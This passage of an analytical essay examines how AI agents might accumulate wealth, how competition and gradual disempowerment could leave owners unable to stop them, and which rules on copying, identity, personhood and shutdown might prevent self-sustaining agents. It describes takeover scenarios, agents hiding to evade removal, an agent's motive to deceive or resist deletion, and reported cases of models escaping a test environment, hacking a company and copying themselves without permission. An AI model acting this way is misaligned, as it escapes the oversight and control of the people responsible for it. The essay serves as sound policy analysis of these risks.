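Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt that inequality would become fixed. The one he finds most plausible is that governments would intervene, since voters who tolerate billionaires today might feel differently about billionaires who have no job and never die. Large families could also divide fortunes, since a billionaire with four children, each of whom also has four, would leave each grandchild a sixteenth of the money. But Alexander doubts that this would matter much, because other billionaires would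 have few children and their fortunes would stay intact.

He also points out that small differences in saving could create enormous new fortunes. If capital grew a thousandfold in a year and everyone received a basic income of $50,000, someone who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have nothing saved. The largest gap might eventually be between people who were alive at the start and people born centuries later.

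Critics object that Trammell and Patel's essay takes human ownership for granted. Its forecast requires people to remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions in markets where machines outthink them, and keep their property rights indefinitely. A commenter on the essay predicts that people's share of capital will fall to roughly zero, partly because AI will have better information.

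The essay's reasoning partly supports this objection. In Trammell and Patel's account, the people who end up with everything start rich, save almost all their income, take the right amount of risk and commit themselves to continuing this way. AI agents start poor, but they could be better than people at the other three. Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to commit an AI to a policy than a person. If agents could own property, the process expected to preserve old fortunes could eventually make the agents richer than anyone.

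AI agents might come to control great wealth even if they couldn't legally own it. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to family trusts and charitable foundations that spend slowly. American foundations typically have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but they could still grow quickly if capital earned many times that. A foundation's human trustees might approve whatever their AI manager suggests. The foundation has no living expenses or heirs, and banks and courts already recognise it as an owner. This seems a more realistic way for AI to control great wealth than a cryptocurrency wallet, though the trustees could still replace the manager.

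### Richer but less powerful

People can own a smaller share of the economy and still become richer. Suppose the economy grows by 30% a year while people's share of it falls by 10% a year. After 20 years they own 12% of all capital, but the economy is 190 times larger, so they have about 23 times as much as before. For this reason, people who expect owners to lose control through leakage often still expect living standards to rise. They worry that other agents would make most of the decisions.

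Something similar happened to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Individual landowners "suffered little in material terms", according to Macmillan's textbook, although they declined as a class. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* finds that the value of peers' estates has recovered to Victorian levels after adjusting for inflation, but not relative to the rest of the economy. Even a minor heir today also has antibiotics and cheap flights, which did not exist in the eighteenth century.

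However, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, which can't be seen from an average. If AI replaced their work, it would make no difference to them whether people as a whole owned 80% of the economy or 99%, unless somebody shared the income with them. But a tiny tax on a vastly larger economy could support everyone comfortably, as long as a government was willing and able to collect it.

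A shrinking share could also make people poorer if agents competed for the same scarce resources. Factories can produce more robots, but land is limited and new power stations take time to build. Suppose a household spends 30% of its income on housing and energy. If its income doubled while agents bid up the price of both tenfold, the same housing and energy would cost one and a half times its new income.

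## Could owners stop the process once it was under way?

Suppose that people still legally own nearly all the agents, servers and companies, have noticed that they are losing control of them, and want to stop. Leakage may have shrunk each owner's share of the economy, but an owner can still order her own agents to shut down. Four things could make that order useless or too costly to give:

- Holding back may cost the owner who goes first more than it saves her.
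- People may depend on the services that the agents provide.
- The agents' decisions may be too fast or too opaque for her to know what to stop.
- Some agents may have no owner to give the order.

### The cost of going first

Imagine two companies, A and B, that each earn $10 billion a year while they limit what their agents can spend and decide. Either company could drop its limits. Its profit would rise by $4 billion, and its competitor would lose $3 billion of business. But unrestrained agents also do damage through accidents, fraud and a growing risk that nobody will be able to control them later. Suppose each unrestrained fleet costs both companies an average of $3 billion a year. The table gives profits in billions of dollars, with A's first:

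| | B keeps its limits | B drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its limits** | 10, 10 | 4, 11 |
| **A drops its limits** | 11, 4 | 5, 5 |

A earns $1 billion more by dropping its limits, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both drop their limits and earn $5 billion each, when they could have earned $10 billion each by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

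Let g be what a company gains by dropping its limits, b the business its competitor loses, and d the damage that each unrestrained fleet does to each company. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

**d < g < b + 2d**

Here d < g < b + 2d, since 3 < 4 < 9. If d were greater than g, each company would gain from restraint even if the other kept going. If g were greater than b + 2d, both companies would prefer the race, and only outsiders would want it stopped.

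A very large owner may be better off keeping its limits even if others drop theirs. In the example, each unrestrained fleet does $6 billion of damage, which the two companies share equally. If A instead owned so much of the economy that it bore 80% of the damage, its own unrestrained fleet would cost it $4.8 billion and bring it only $4 billion, so A would keep its limits whatever B did. But B would bear only $1.2 billion of the damage from its own fleet, so it would still drop its limits. A's restraint would halve the number of unrestrained fleets but would not stop the process.

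A diversified owner has a similar reason to want restraint. When A drops its limits, A earns $1 billion more and B earns $6 billion less, so a fund with 10% of each company loses $500 million. Large index funds own shares in many competing companies. But a fund with 10% of the votes can't order managers to hold back, and competition law might prevent it from asking two rivals to compete less.

The game also changes if the damage is a single disaster that one unrestrained fleet could cause. Suppose it costs each company $6 billion on average, whether one fleet or both are unrestrained. A company that drops its limits alone then earns $8 billion, less than the $10 billion it would earn if both kept them. A company that keeps its limits alone earns only $1 billion, and if both drop them, each earns $5 billion. Each company should therefore keep its limits if it thinks the other is more than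 two-thirds likely to do the same. The companies mainly need a reliable way to check on each other here.

The companies might cooperate even in the original game, because they would play it every year. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical essay, argues that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and governments, and that a repeated prisoner's dilemma allows stable cooperation. The figures above support this. If A broke an agreement and B never held back again, A would gain $1 billion in the first year and lose $5 billion every year after. Breaking the agreement would pay only if A valued a dollar of next year's profit at less than a sixth of a dollar this year.

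Cooperation is harder with 20 companies. If they shared the same total damage and lost business, a company that broke the agreement would gain $3.7 billion in the first year, because it would bear only a twentieth of the damage it caused. It would keep the agreement only if it valued next year's profit at 43% or more of this year's. Most companies value future profit more highly than that. But for the agreement to hold, the companies would also have to be able to find out who had cheated, and a year's lead would have to be too short to win the market permanently.

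Companies sometimes hold back before their competitors do. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned release, while its competitors continued to sell their models. But cancelling one model is a much smaller sacrifice than permanently restraining every agent a company runs.

### The production web

If many companies are involved, stopping one may achieve very little. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story in which companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and those that don't fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

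At first, almost everyone benefits, because goods become very cheap and the workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. But the companies' own boards can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or merely keeping them satisfied. Courts can't help, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they need the factories too much to close them. The machines gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

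Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries adopt looser rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to relax their own rules or fall behind. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find it would mean civil war against the companies and everybody who depends on them.

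All the versions end the same way because the same competitive pressure drives them. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when somebody interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant, any of whom can lead. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and she catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to stay behind.

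If 20 companies each supply a twentieth of a market and one shuts down its agents, the other 19 need to grow by only about 5% to replace it, and its customers would hardly notice. Critch therefore thinks that controlling particular AI systems or companies won't be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure. He doesn't think every such process is harmful. For example, he would welcome competition between organisations that develop better ways to regulate AI.

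One objection is that a company could be fully automated and still do what its shareholders want. It could trade in the same web and be just as efficient, so competition alone doesn't explain why it would use its resources against its shareholders. Critch's stories avoid this problem by giving the companies hidden objectives, which training has shaped in ways that nobody understands. Much of the danger therefore comes from misaligned AI rather than competition.

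A company can be completely loyal to its shareholders and still harm everybody else. In the game above, both companies' agents might do exactly what their owners want and still leave them with half the profit they could have had. Critch's stories show how such losses could build up across an economy, but they are fiction and provide no evidence about how likely this is.

### Gradual disempowerment

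Governments and voters could step in to stop the process Critch describes, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over governments and culture as well as the economy, even if no AI system tried to seize power. They think these institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy, so an economy that ruined its workers would lose both its labour and its customers. People would lose this protection if AI did the work.

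The same applies to governments. Suppose a government raises $60 of every $100 in tax from wages. A general strike would threaten most of its income, so it has to take workers seriously. If it later raises $5 from wages and $95 from the profits of AI companies, it can ignore a strike but not a threat by those companies to move abroad. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil money, whose governments tend to depend less on their citizens. Rulers also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders in a way that machines replacing them might not.

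Culture has had a similar limit. A belief that badly harmed the people who held it has spread less, because communities that adopted it lost out to others. If AI systems wrote, shared and recommended most of what people read, a belief could keep spreading no matter how badly it harmed the people who held it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a harmful economy can influence the government that might correct it, and the public opinion that might correct both. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. An AI company could do the same by replacing its staff with agents and spending some of the extra profit on lobbying and on advertisements that present automation as progress. A government that depends on the company's taxes might then relax the rules, and voters who get their news and much of their companionship from AI would be less likely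 to object. The company could then grow further and spend more on the next campaign.

Trying to fix one problem can make another worse. If the government taxed AI profits and gave everyone an income, people could afford to live without jobs, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Letting the government control AI-generated media could protect people from manipulation, but it would give officials more power over what people believe.

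David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that every political party might promise to keep humans in charge, but competition would stop any of them from doing it. He compares the human owners of a machine economy to a "useless head of state", like a king who once had absolute power and now performs ceremonies. Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. But he concedes that he has no decisive argument against the possibility that people could collect a small rent from the machine economy forever, so his estimate seems hard to justify from the argument about competition alone.

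An owner who wanted to stop gradual disempowerment would have no obvious place to start. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single agent or event causes it, and concludes that much of the response would have to be managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

The effects of the process might also interrupt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues without a break while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or political unrest could disrupt investment, chip production and the construction of power stations. That might give owners time to act, though probably not under conditions they would choose.

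### Would informed owners step in?

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that owners who understood what was happening could still change what their AI did. This requires AI systems to report honestly, governments not to give agents strong property rights, and countries to avoid a war in which holding back would mean defeat. Under these conditions, shareholders don't need to follow every decision. Most people today don't know what the companies in their pension fund did last week, but they still receive the returns.

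*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that if researchers solved alignment, leaders could ask truthful, extremely capable assistants whether they were about to lose control. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as a small group taking nearly all the power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. It also points out that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond.

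Defenders of the argument answer that knowing about a problem doesn't remove the incentive to continue. A chief executive who discovers that her company is doing something harmful to stay competitive can stop it there, but her competitors will carry on. Their usual example is climate change, where governments have had detailed scientific warnings for decades and still do too little.

Owners may also prefer not to know about the risks. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a stronger version of this argument than the one it criticises. In its scenario, which has about 20 leading AI companies, people who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it and choose AI systems that play down distant risks. More cautious people start fewer AI companies and use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks. Market selection would therefore favour the owners least likely to stop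 the process.

The critics seem right that honest AI would solve much of the problem of speed and opacity. Nobody can follow thousands of trades a second, but a stock exchange can set a rule in advance that halts trading when prices fall too far. An owner could likewise cap what her agents spend in a day and have other agents explain anything unusual. However, the EY survey suggests few organisations are ready to do this.

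Speed can also matter before anyone has lost political or economic power. According to a reader's comment on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and over a weekend moved their operations between public services without any human involvement. OpenAI had every right to stop them, but an owner can use that right only if it notices what the agents are doing in time.

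The critics' reply is much weaker against competition, because an honest assistant would tell A's managers that they would earn more by dropping their limits. It might also suggest an agreement with B, but it couldn't make B sign. If the critics are right that a few people would keep control, those people could stop the process whenever they liked, but everyone else would depend on them choosing to do so.

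### Agents that nobody owns

Even an informed and determined owner can do nothing about an agent that doesn't belong to her. In Critch's last story, a company releases free software for building decentralised autonomous organisations, which hold money and make deals without a manager. Dozens exist after 60 days, and after 150 days they do business with almost every major company. Within a year they are giving away houses, cars and yachts, partly so that homeowners won't support regulation. This is far beyond what agents can do today, when few can pay even for their own computing. But ownerless agents that became rich could, as in the story, give people reasons to leave them alone.

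Trying to remove such agents could make the survivors harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics. In a passage Boudry quotes, they warn that any attempt at control that isn't completely effective will select for the ability to get around it.

Suppose 10,000 ownerless agents are running and 100 of them happen to be good at hiding. A security sweep removes 99% of the ordinary agents but only half of the hiders, leaving 99 ordinary agents and 50 hiders. If the survivors multiply until there are 10,000 again, about a third will be hiders. The first sweep removes 98.5% of the agents, an identical second sweep removes 83%, and a third removes only 52% because by then nearly all the agents are hiders.

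The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that human control over the reproduction of AI systems therefore has to be "absolute and complete". That would be enough, but it may be more than necessary. In the example, each sweep still removes half of the hiders. If they can't double their numbers before the next sweep, they will die out as well. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, because a disease dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average.

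Hiding may also make it hard for a self-sustaining agent to earn money without stealing, because it would have to avoid customers and hosting companies, both of which can report it. Bacteria don't have this problem because they don't need to attract customers.

Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics. He thinks somebody will probably release self-copying agents eventually, and that getting rid of them all would be very hard. But he expects a lasting contest, like the one with computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe. A new virus has an advantage until security companies recognise it, and some viruses change their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have still caught up long before every computer was infected. Elsewhere, Boudry calls the history of computer viruses a decades-long natural experiment in software that spreads by itself. Such programs have been loose since the 1980s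 and can now reach billions of machines, but they haven't come close to making civilisation collapse.

He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. Humans did wipe out many large animals, but those animals had no intelligent defenders, whereas people would have obedient AI systems to hunt the feral ones. He thinks the contest could end in disaster only if one system improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond. A reader of his essay sees another reason for optimism in feral dogs, which keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors. Agents that began as obedient products might also stay fairly docile for a while, though selection could eventually change that.

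The history of computer viruses is good evidence that defenders can live with hostile software for a long time, but weaker evidence about software that evolves, since most viruses have no source of variation. Even when a virus disguises its code, it usually still does the same thing, and a person has to write any real improvement. Ownerless agents that could rewrite their own methods might adapt much faster. Defenders would have better AI too, so it is hard to say which side would gain more.

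The comparison with parasites also depends on agents needing people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, which is one reason parasites rarely do so. An agent that earns its income from human customers is in a similar position, but one that trades only with other agents is not. Müller and colleagues also regard a harmful arms race as a danger in itself. A contest that never ends could be very expensive, even if civilisation survives it.

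### Which obstacles could money or law overcome?

The table ranks the four obstacles from easiest to hardest to overcome:

| Obstacle | Could money overcome it? | Could law overcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| Going first is costly | Yes, if owners can pay one another to hold back | Yes, if the law binds every competitor |
| Decisions are too fast or opaque | Mostly, by paying for independent checks | Partly, by requiring records and spending limits |
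| People depend on the agents | Only with years of preparation | No, because an order can't replace the service |
| Some agents have no owner | No, but it can pay for defence | No, but it can make survival harder for them |

The cost of going first is the easiest to deal with, because owners would gain from solving it. If A and B each promised the other $2 billion a year for keeping its limits, both would earn more by keeping them, and the two payments would cancel out. A fine of more than $1 billion a year for dropping the limits would also work. Either solution needs a court that both companies must obey, which is harder to arrange if they are in different countries. It also needs a government willing to act, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a reason to doubt that a government dependent on AI taxes would be willing.

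Owners can buy a good deal of oversight, because the technology that makes agents fast also makes them cheap to check. But this works only if the checkers are honest and don't share the faults of the agents they check. If a company used the same model for both jobs, it might miss the most important mistakes.

Dependence is harder to deal with because owners have to prepare before they need to shut the agents down. Suppose a country could keep enough trained staff and manual systems to survive without its agents for $2 billion a year, and that a sudden shutdown without this backup would cost $500 billion. The backup would be worth paying for if the chance of needing it in any year was above 0.4%. A single company has much less reason to pay, since competitors without a backup could charge less and most of the benefit would go to other people. Once the staff have gone, money can't replace them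 overnight. A hospital that closed its pharmacy five years ago could legally switch off the agents that supply its medicines, but its patients would still need the medicines that day.

Agents without owners are the hardest to eliminate, because they have no owner who could order them to stop or be paid to do so. While they are few and poor, money and law may be enough to keep their numbers down. If people came to depend on them as well, even a government that could remove them might decide not to.

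## Which rules could keep agents from becoming self-sustaining?

Ownerless agents are hard to remove once there are many of them, so most proposed rules try to stop agents from getting that far. A line of independent agents would have to make copies, hold money and run without anybody who answers for it. It would also grow much more easily if it could legally own property. The table gives a rule for each step:

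| Step | Rule | Who would enforce it | In force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A person must approve each copy | Developers and hosting companies | No |
| Holding money | Every account has an identified person behind it | Banks, payment companies and hosts | For bank accounts, but not for every cryptocurrency wallet |
| Owning property | AI has no legal personhood | Courts | Yes, in the United States |
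| Running without a responsible person | A named person must be able to stop the agent | Hosts and regulators | No general rule |

### Copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to control when AI systems can reproduce. They propose to "gate replication" and to treat variants of a model as genetic material in the abstract of their April 2026 paper, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. Rana and Singh turn the comparison with genes into a rule that developers of high-impact agents record the ancestry of each variant, including its prompts, saved memories, tools and any changes to the model. If Agent S started defrauding customers, the record would show which ancestor first behaved this way and which relatives had inherited the behaviour, so hosts could stop them all at once.

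Rana and Singh also propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would check an agent system for five properties. Agent A has all of them, but an ordinary business agent can have several too:

| Property | Agent A | A shop's email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starts copies by itself | Yes | No |
| Keeps prompts, memories or tools that later versions can inherit | Yes | Yes, if the shop reuses its notes |
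| Changes what later versions inherit | Yes | Yes, if it writes its own notes |
| Faces selection | Yes, through bankruptcy | Yes, through the shop's decision to keep it |
| Can act on the outside world | Yes, through a browser and a wallet | Yes, through email |

A regulator that only counted life-like properties would flag a large share of useful agents. The best way to tell self-sustaining agents from other useful agents is whether they can start copies of themselves, because if they can't, a person still decides which agents multiply.

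Rana and Singh would allow an agent's release only if it couldn't rent cloud servers or deploy itself without supervision. It would also have to run in a closed-off environment, with an independent log of its riskiest actions, and pass shutdown tests that its developers had planned in advance. Each variant would carry a revocable digital signature. These conditions are fairly easy to audit, but although Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, they don't say how much variation or selection is too much.

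Under a signature rule, a host would run an agent only if its signature was valid, so Agent B, with its new note about debugging, couldn't start until a person had signed it. But if the rule covered every note an agent wrote for itself, an owner with thousands of agents would soon approve the changes without reading them. Requiring a signature only when an agent makes a copy would take much less of the owner's time, and a person would still have to approve a change before it spread to other agents.

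Hosts can stop a population of unowned agents from sustaining itself without refusing every copy. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of lasting a month and starts an average of 0.6 copies in that time. After a month, each agent has on average become 1.2 agents, counting itself if it survives, so the population grows. If hosts refuse half of the copies, the average falls to 0.9 and the population eventually dies out.

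But the hosts might refuse half of the copies only because half of the hosts check signatures. In that case, an agent that tries a second random host after each refusal will place 75% of its copies. This raises the average to 1.05, so the population grows again. An agent that can identify the hosts that don't check can ignore the rule altogether. This is a good reason for the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research to ask for centralised control, but no government can impose it on hosts in every country.

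Developers are much less able to enforce rules on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer that sells access to its model can block an account that starts hundreds of agents. If it has published the weights, it can't see who is running the model, and a user can retrain the model to ignore any rule about asking permission. A government could stop developers from publishing future models, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have.

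Hosts could still enforce the rule, because a large model needs expensive hardware no matter who made it. A hobbyist with a few graphics processors can run a few agents at home, but a population that grows a thousandfold needs roughly a thousand times as much computing power. Networks on which thousands of people rent out their own processors would be the hardest hosts to police.

An agent could also steal computing power instead of renting it. Müller and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in the machines they attacked. A licensing rule would not prevent this, so controlling replication also depends on ordinary computer security.

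### Holding money

If every account an agent used belonged to an identified person, the authorities would know whom to contact when something went wrong. Banks already check who their customers are, but cryptocurrency networks don't. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, Hoppe (2026) describes the problem this way: agents can move money through their wallets without becoming legally responsible for what they do.

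Estonia is considering a register of agents. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes a draft that would let people register an "agent code", which the authorities could use to check whom an agent is acting for. The government first planned to include companies and allow several agents per person, but has since narrowed the plan to individuals with one agent each. Experts warn that the register could create security risks and fail to achieve its aims. One obvious risk is that someone who stole a person's code could make an agent appear to act for that person.

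In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has published a discussion draft called the AI AGENT Act. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026), Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a duty for agents to act in their users' interests. 商傳媒's Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026) adds that the Federal Trade Commission would set security and identity standards and certify independent bodies to vet the companies that provide agents. Each agent would be linked to the identity of its human operator, and users could withdraw its permission to act.

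Warner's draft would also make it easier for agents to operate, because online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers would have to let users choose at least one approved agent provider. The draft is therefore mainly a consumer protection and competition bill. It would help honest agents prove whom they work for, but would do much less about an agent that stayed off the big platforms.

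Standards for companies may arrive sooner than laws. Many firms that trade in financial markets already have a legal entity identifier, a code that shows which organisation is behind a transaction. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) describes a proposal from GLEIF, the foundation that oversees these codes, to extend them to agents that make payments. A shop could then check which company had sent an agent, what it was allowed to do and for how long. In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies themselves had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

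Identity rules can fail in at least three ways. An agent can pretend to be a person by using its owner's ordinary accounts. It can pay somebody to register for it, and $50 might persuade someone who doesn't understand the risk. Or it can stick to cryptocurrency and to businesses that don't ask for identification.

Identity checks on cloud accounts would probably catch more self-sustaining agents than checks on wallets, because an agent needs a computer to run on but doesn't need a bank. If hosts had to know who was behind each account, money in an anonymous wallet would be much less useful to an agent. Honest users would lose some privacy and have more paperwork, and the checks would be most expensive for small hosts.

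### Owning property

American law already denies AI systems legal personhood, and several states have passed laws to preserve that position. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022.

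Other states may follow. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March, and in June bills were pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in a court case that was also pending. None of the laws or bills has an expiry date.

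The bans have little immediate effect, because AI systems already had no rights. Their main purpose is to stop judges from recognising AI as a person later. Many also cover matters unrelated to markets. The Ohio General Assembly's bill, *H. B. No. 469*, declares AI systems "nonsentient" as well as barring them from personhood, though a law meant only to stop agents from getting rich would not need to mention consciousness.

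A ban on personhood also doesn't stop an agent from controlling property through a company. A person could set up a limited liability company (LLC), put an AI agent in charge and then give up their membership, leaving the company with no human members. *Human Indignity* (2018) summarises work by the legal scholars Bayern and LoPucki on this loophole. The company would legally own the property, but the software would exercise the company's rights to make contracts, hire lawyers and perhaps spend money on political campaigns.

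It is unclear whether this would work. A 2023 essay co-written by Nay argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge (cited in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). But in January 2026 Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, said that AI probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" involved, Government Technology reports. Both could be right, since a person could provide those and then leave. AI Frontiers notes that the bans don't settle whether something that isn't a person can run a company.

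Delaware may soon create a type of company designed for AI managers. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes the plan for this "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which the legal AI firm Norm Ai is developing with Patibanda-Sanchez's office. She and Nay, who runs Norm Ai, argued in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity would make an agent's conduct visible and give people it harms a clear target for their claims. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the plan wrote it with the founder of the firm building it.

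The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would keep AICs under fairly tight control. An AI agent would manage the company, but the company would have exactly one owner, either a person or an ordinary Delaware business. The owner could take money out as long as enough capital remained, and could change the agent's abilities and training. During a trial period, a state committee would have to approve each AIC. Each trial would last up to 24 months. The owner would have to be able to shut the agent down, and the secretary of state could order the company to dissolve.

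If Agent A ran an AIC, it could sign contracts and hold money in the company's name, but its owner could still withdraw any money above the required capital and switch the agent off. Agent A also couldn't found another AIC directly, because the draft doesn't allow one AIC to own another. But its AIC might be able to buy an ordinary company and have that company own the new AIC, since the draft's definition of an owner doesn't exclude this. The committee could refuse to allow this, but once the trial ended, the outcome would depend on whatever rules replaced the trial.

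Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose companies run only by machines. They argue that almost any rights for AI would lead to more, until people lost power. They want a human in control of every AI system, a register of systems, and decisions that people can read in court. The Delaware draft meets some of these demands, since it requires an owner, a registration number and a signed record of everything the agent does. Their objection would be much stronger against a later law that dropped the owner requirement.

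### The case for letting AI own things

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work AI Frontiers summarises, argue that denying AI property would make it more dangerous. They think advanced AI should be able to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold it accountable. A court can't fine an agent that owns nothing. Even an agent without feelings would have a reason to obey the law if breaking it meant losing the money and computing power it needed to reach its goals.

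Supporters of AI rights add that an agent without rights has a reason to deceive people. For example, an agent that wants only to make paperclips and is about as capable as a human might try to escape or hide what it wants if it can't own anything and its owner may delete it at any time. If the same agent can earn money and buy a paperclip factory, it could lose everything it has built by committing theft or fraud.

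Suppose an agent could steal $10,000 with a 30% risk of getting caught, in which case it must return the money and forfeit its savings. On average, it would gain $7,000 if it had no savings but lose $8,000 if it had saved $50,000. The theft loses money on average once the agent has saved more than about $23,300.

On these figures, an agent needs savings of more than twice whatever it could steal. The more agents could steal, the richer they would have to be for the threat to work, so this approach relies on agents accumulating wealth, which other rules try to prevent. An agent that can copy itself could also keep its savings in one copy and send another, with no savings to lose, to commit the crime. Human owners could do something similar. Zucca notes, in the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI entities cost almost nothing to create,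 so an owner can split a business among many that each hold very little capital.

Critics also doubt that property rights would end the conflict. An agent that can own a factory can make more paperclips than one that can't, but it might make even more if it also cheated its suppliers. Whatever the laws are, some agents will want to break them. Human laws work partly because most people, including most police officers and judges, don't spend their time looking for profitable crimes. Supporters answer that even quite ruthless companies and countries can mostly trade peacefully, because institutions make it worthwhile. That is a fair reply while people control the courts, the police and the power stations, but it is less convincing for a future in which agents run all three.

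The case for rights also assumes agents that weigh up rewards and penalties. Selection could cause trouble even if every agent obeyed the law. Among agents that owned their earnings, the thriftiest would come to hold a growing share of the capital, and they would no longer need nominees. Legal ownership would therefore make law-abiding agents more likely and rich, independent agents more likely too. It would affect each of the four marks of life-like behaviour:

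| Mark | If AI can't own property | If AI can own property and make contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | An agent can control a wallet or use a nominee, at some cost and risk | An agent can own factories, borrow money and sue people who don't pay |
| Keeping itself running | It depends on accounts in other people's names | It can sign its own contracts for servers and electricity |
| Making copies that vary | Little direct effect, because copying software doesn't require ownership | It can pay for copies openly and might leave them property |
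| Resisting removal | Its owner can stop it at will, so it may have a reason to hide | It may have a right to a hearing, but less reason to hide |

Giving an agent rights need not prevent people from switching it off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances people's rights against each other and would not rule out an off-switch for an AI system with rights. Officials would have to follow a fair procedure before using it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares shutdown to a carmaker's recall of faulty cars. If the faulty products were persons with fundamental rights, the recall would have to respect those rights, but courts could still weigh them against other people's safety.

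A fair procedure could be too slow to stop agents that multiply. If the number of agents doubled every week, one agent could become 256 during an eight-week wait for a hearing. A law could let officials suspend the agents immediately and hold the hearing afterwards, as they can when they seize contaminated food. Suspension would be less drastic for software than for a living thing, because officials could restart an agent from a saved copy if the hearing went in its favour.

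AI Frontiers opposes both a permanent ban on personhood and legal status for today's language models. It suggests narrower rules, such as a ban on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, and small trials of limited legal status. This seems sensible as long as each trial keeps an owner who can end it. Granting agents property later is much easier than taking it back after they have used it to buy servers, hire lawyers and gain allies.

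### Running without a responsible person

A rule could require every agent to have a named person with the power and the duty to stop it. Hosts would refuse to run an agent without such a person, and a regulator would penalise people who neglected the duty. Registration alone wouldn't be enough, because the engineer could have registered Agent A on the first day and still abandoned it.

Permission that expires would deal better with neglect. If an agent's right to use its accounts lasted 90 days and only a person could renew it, Agent A would stop about three months after the engineer lost interest, however much money it had. An owner who spent two minutes renewing each of 5,000 agents would need 167 hours every 90 days. At $60 an hour, that comes to $10,000, or $2 an agent, which is little for an agent that does anything useful. But she might renew all 5,000 with one click, or an agent with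 access to her passwords might do it for her. The host would have to check that a person was renewing them, and even that wouldn't prove she had looked at what the agents were doing.

Another proposal would ban only agents that pursue long-term plans of their own and can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. It would still allow agents that automate a business process or organise an event. Its supporters think the ban would cost the economy little, because customers have little reason to want independent agents. They would also require companies to keep a person involved in decisions, or at least able to audit and control the agent, to stop agents from gradually gaining autonomy.

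Supporters of a ban point out that regulation has held back whole fields before, including nuclear power and genetic engineering. But a nuclear power station is much harder to hide than a computer program, so the comparison works better for large data centres than for someone running a few agents at home. The supporters expect the ban only to buy time, and think people will eventually need obedient AI to keep independent agents from gaining much power.

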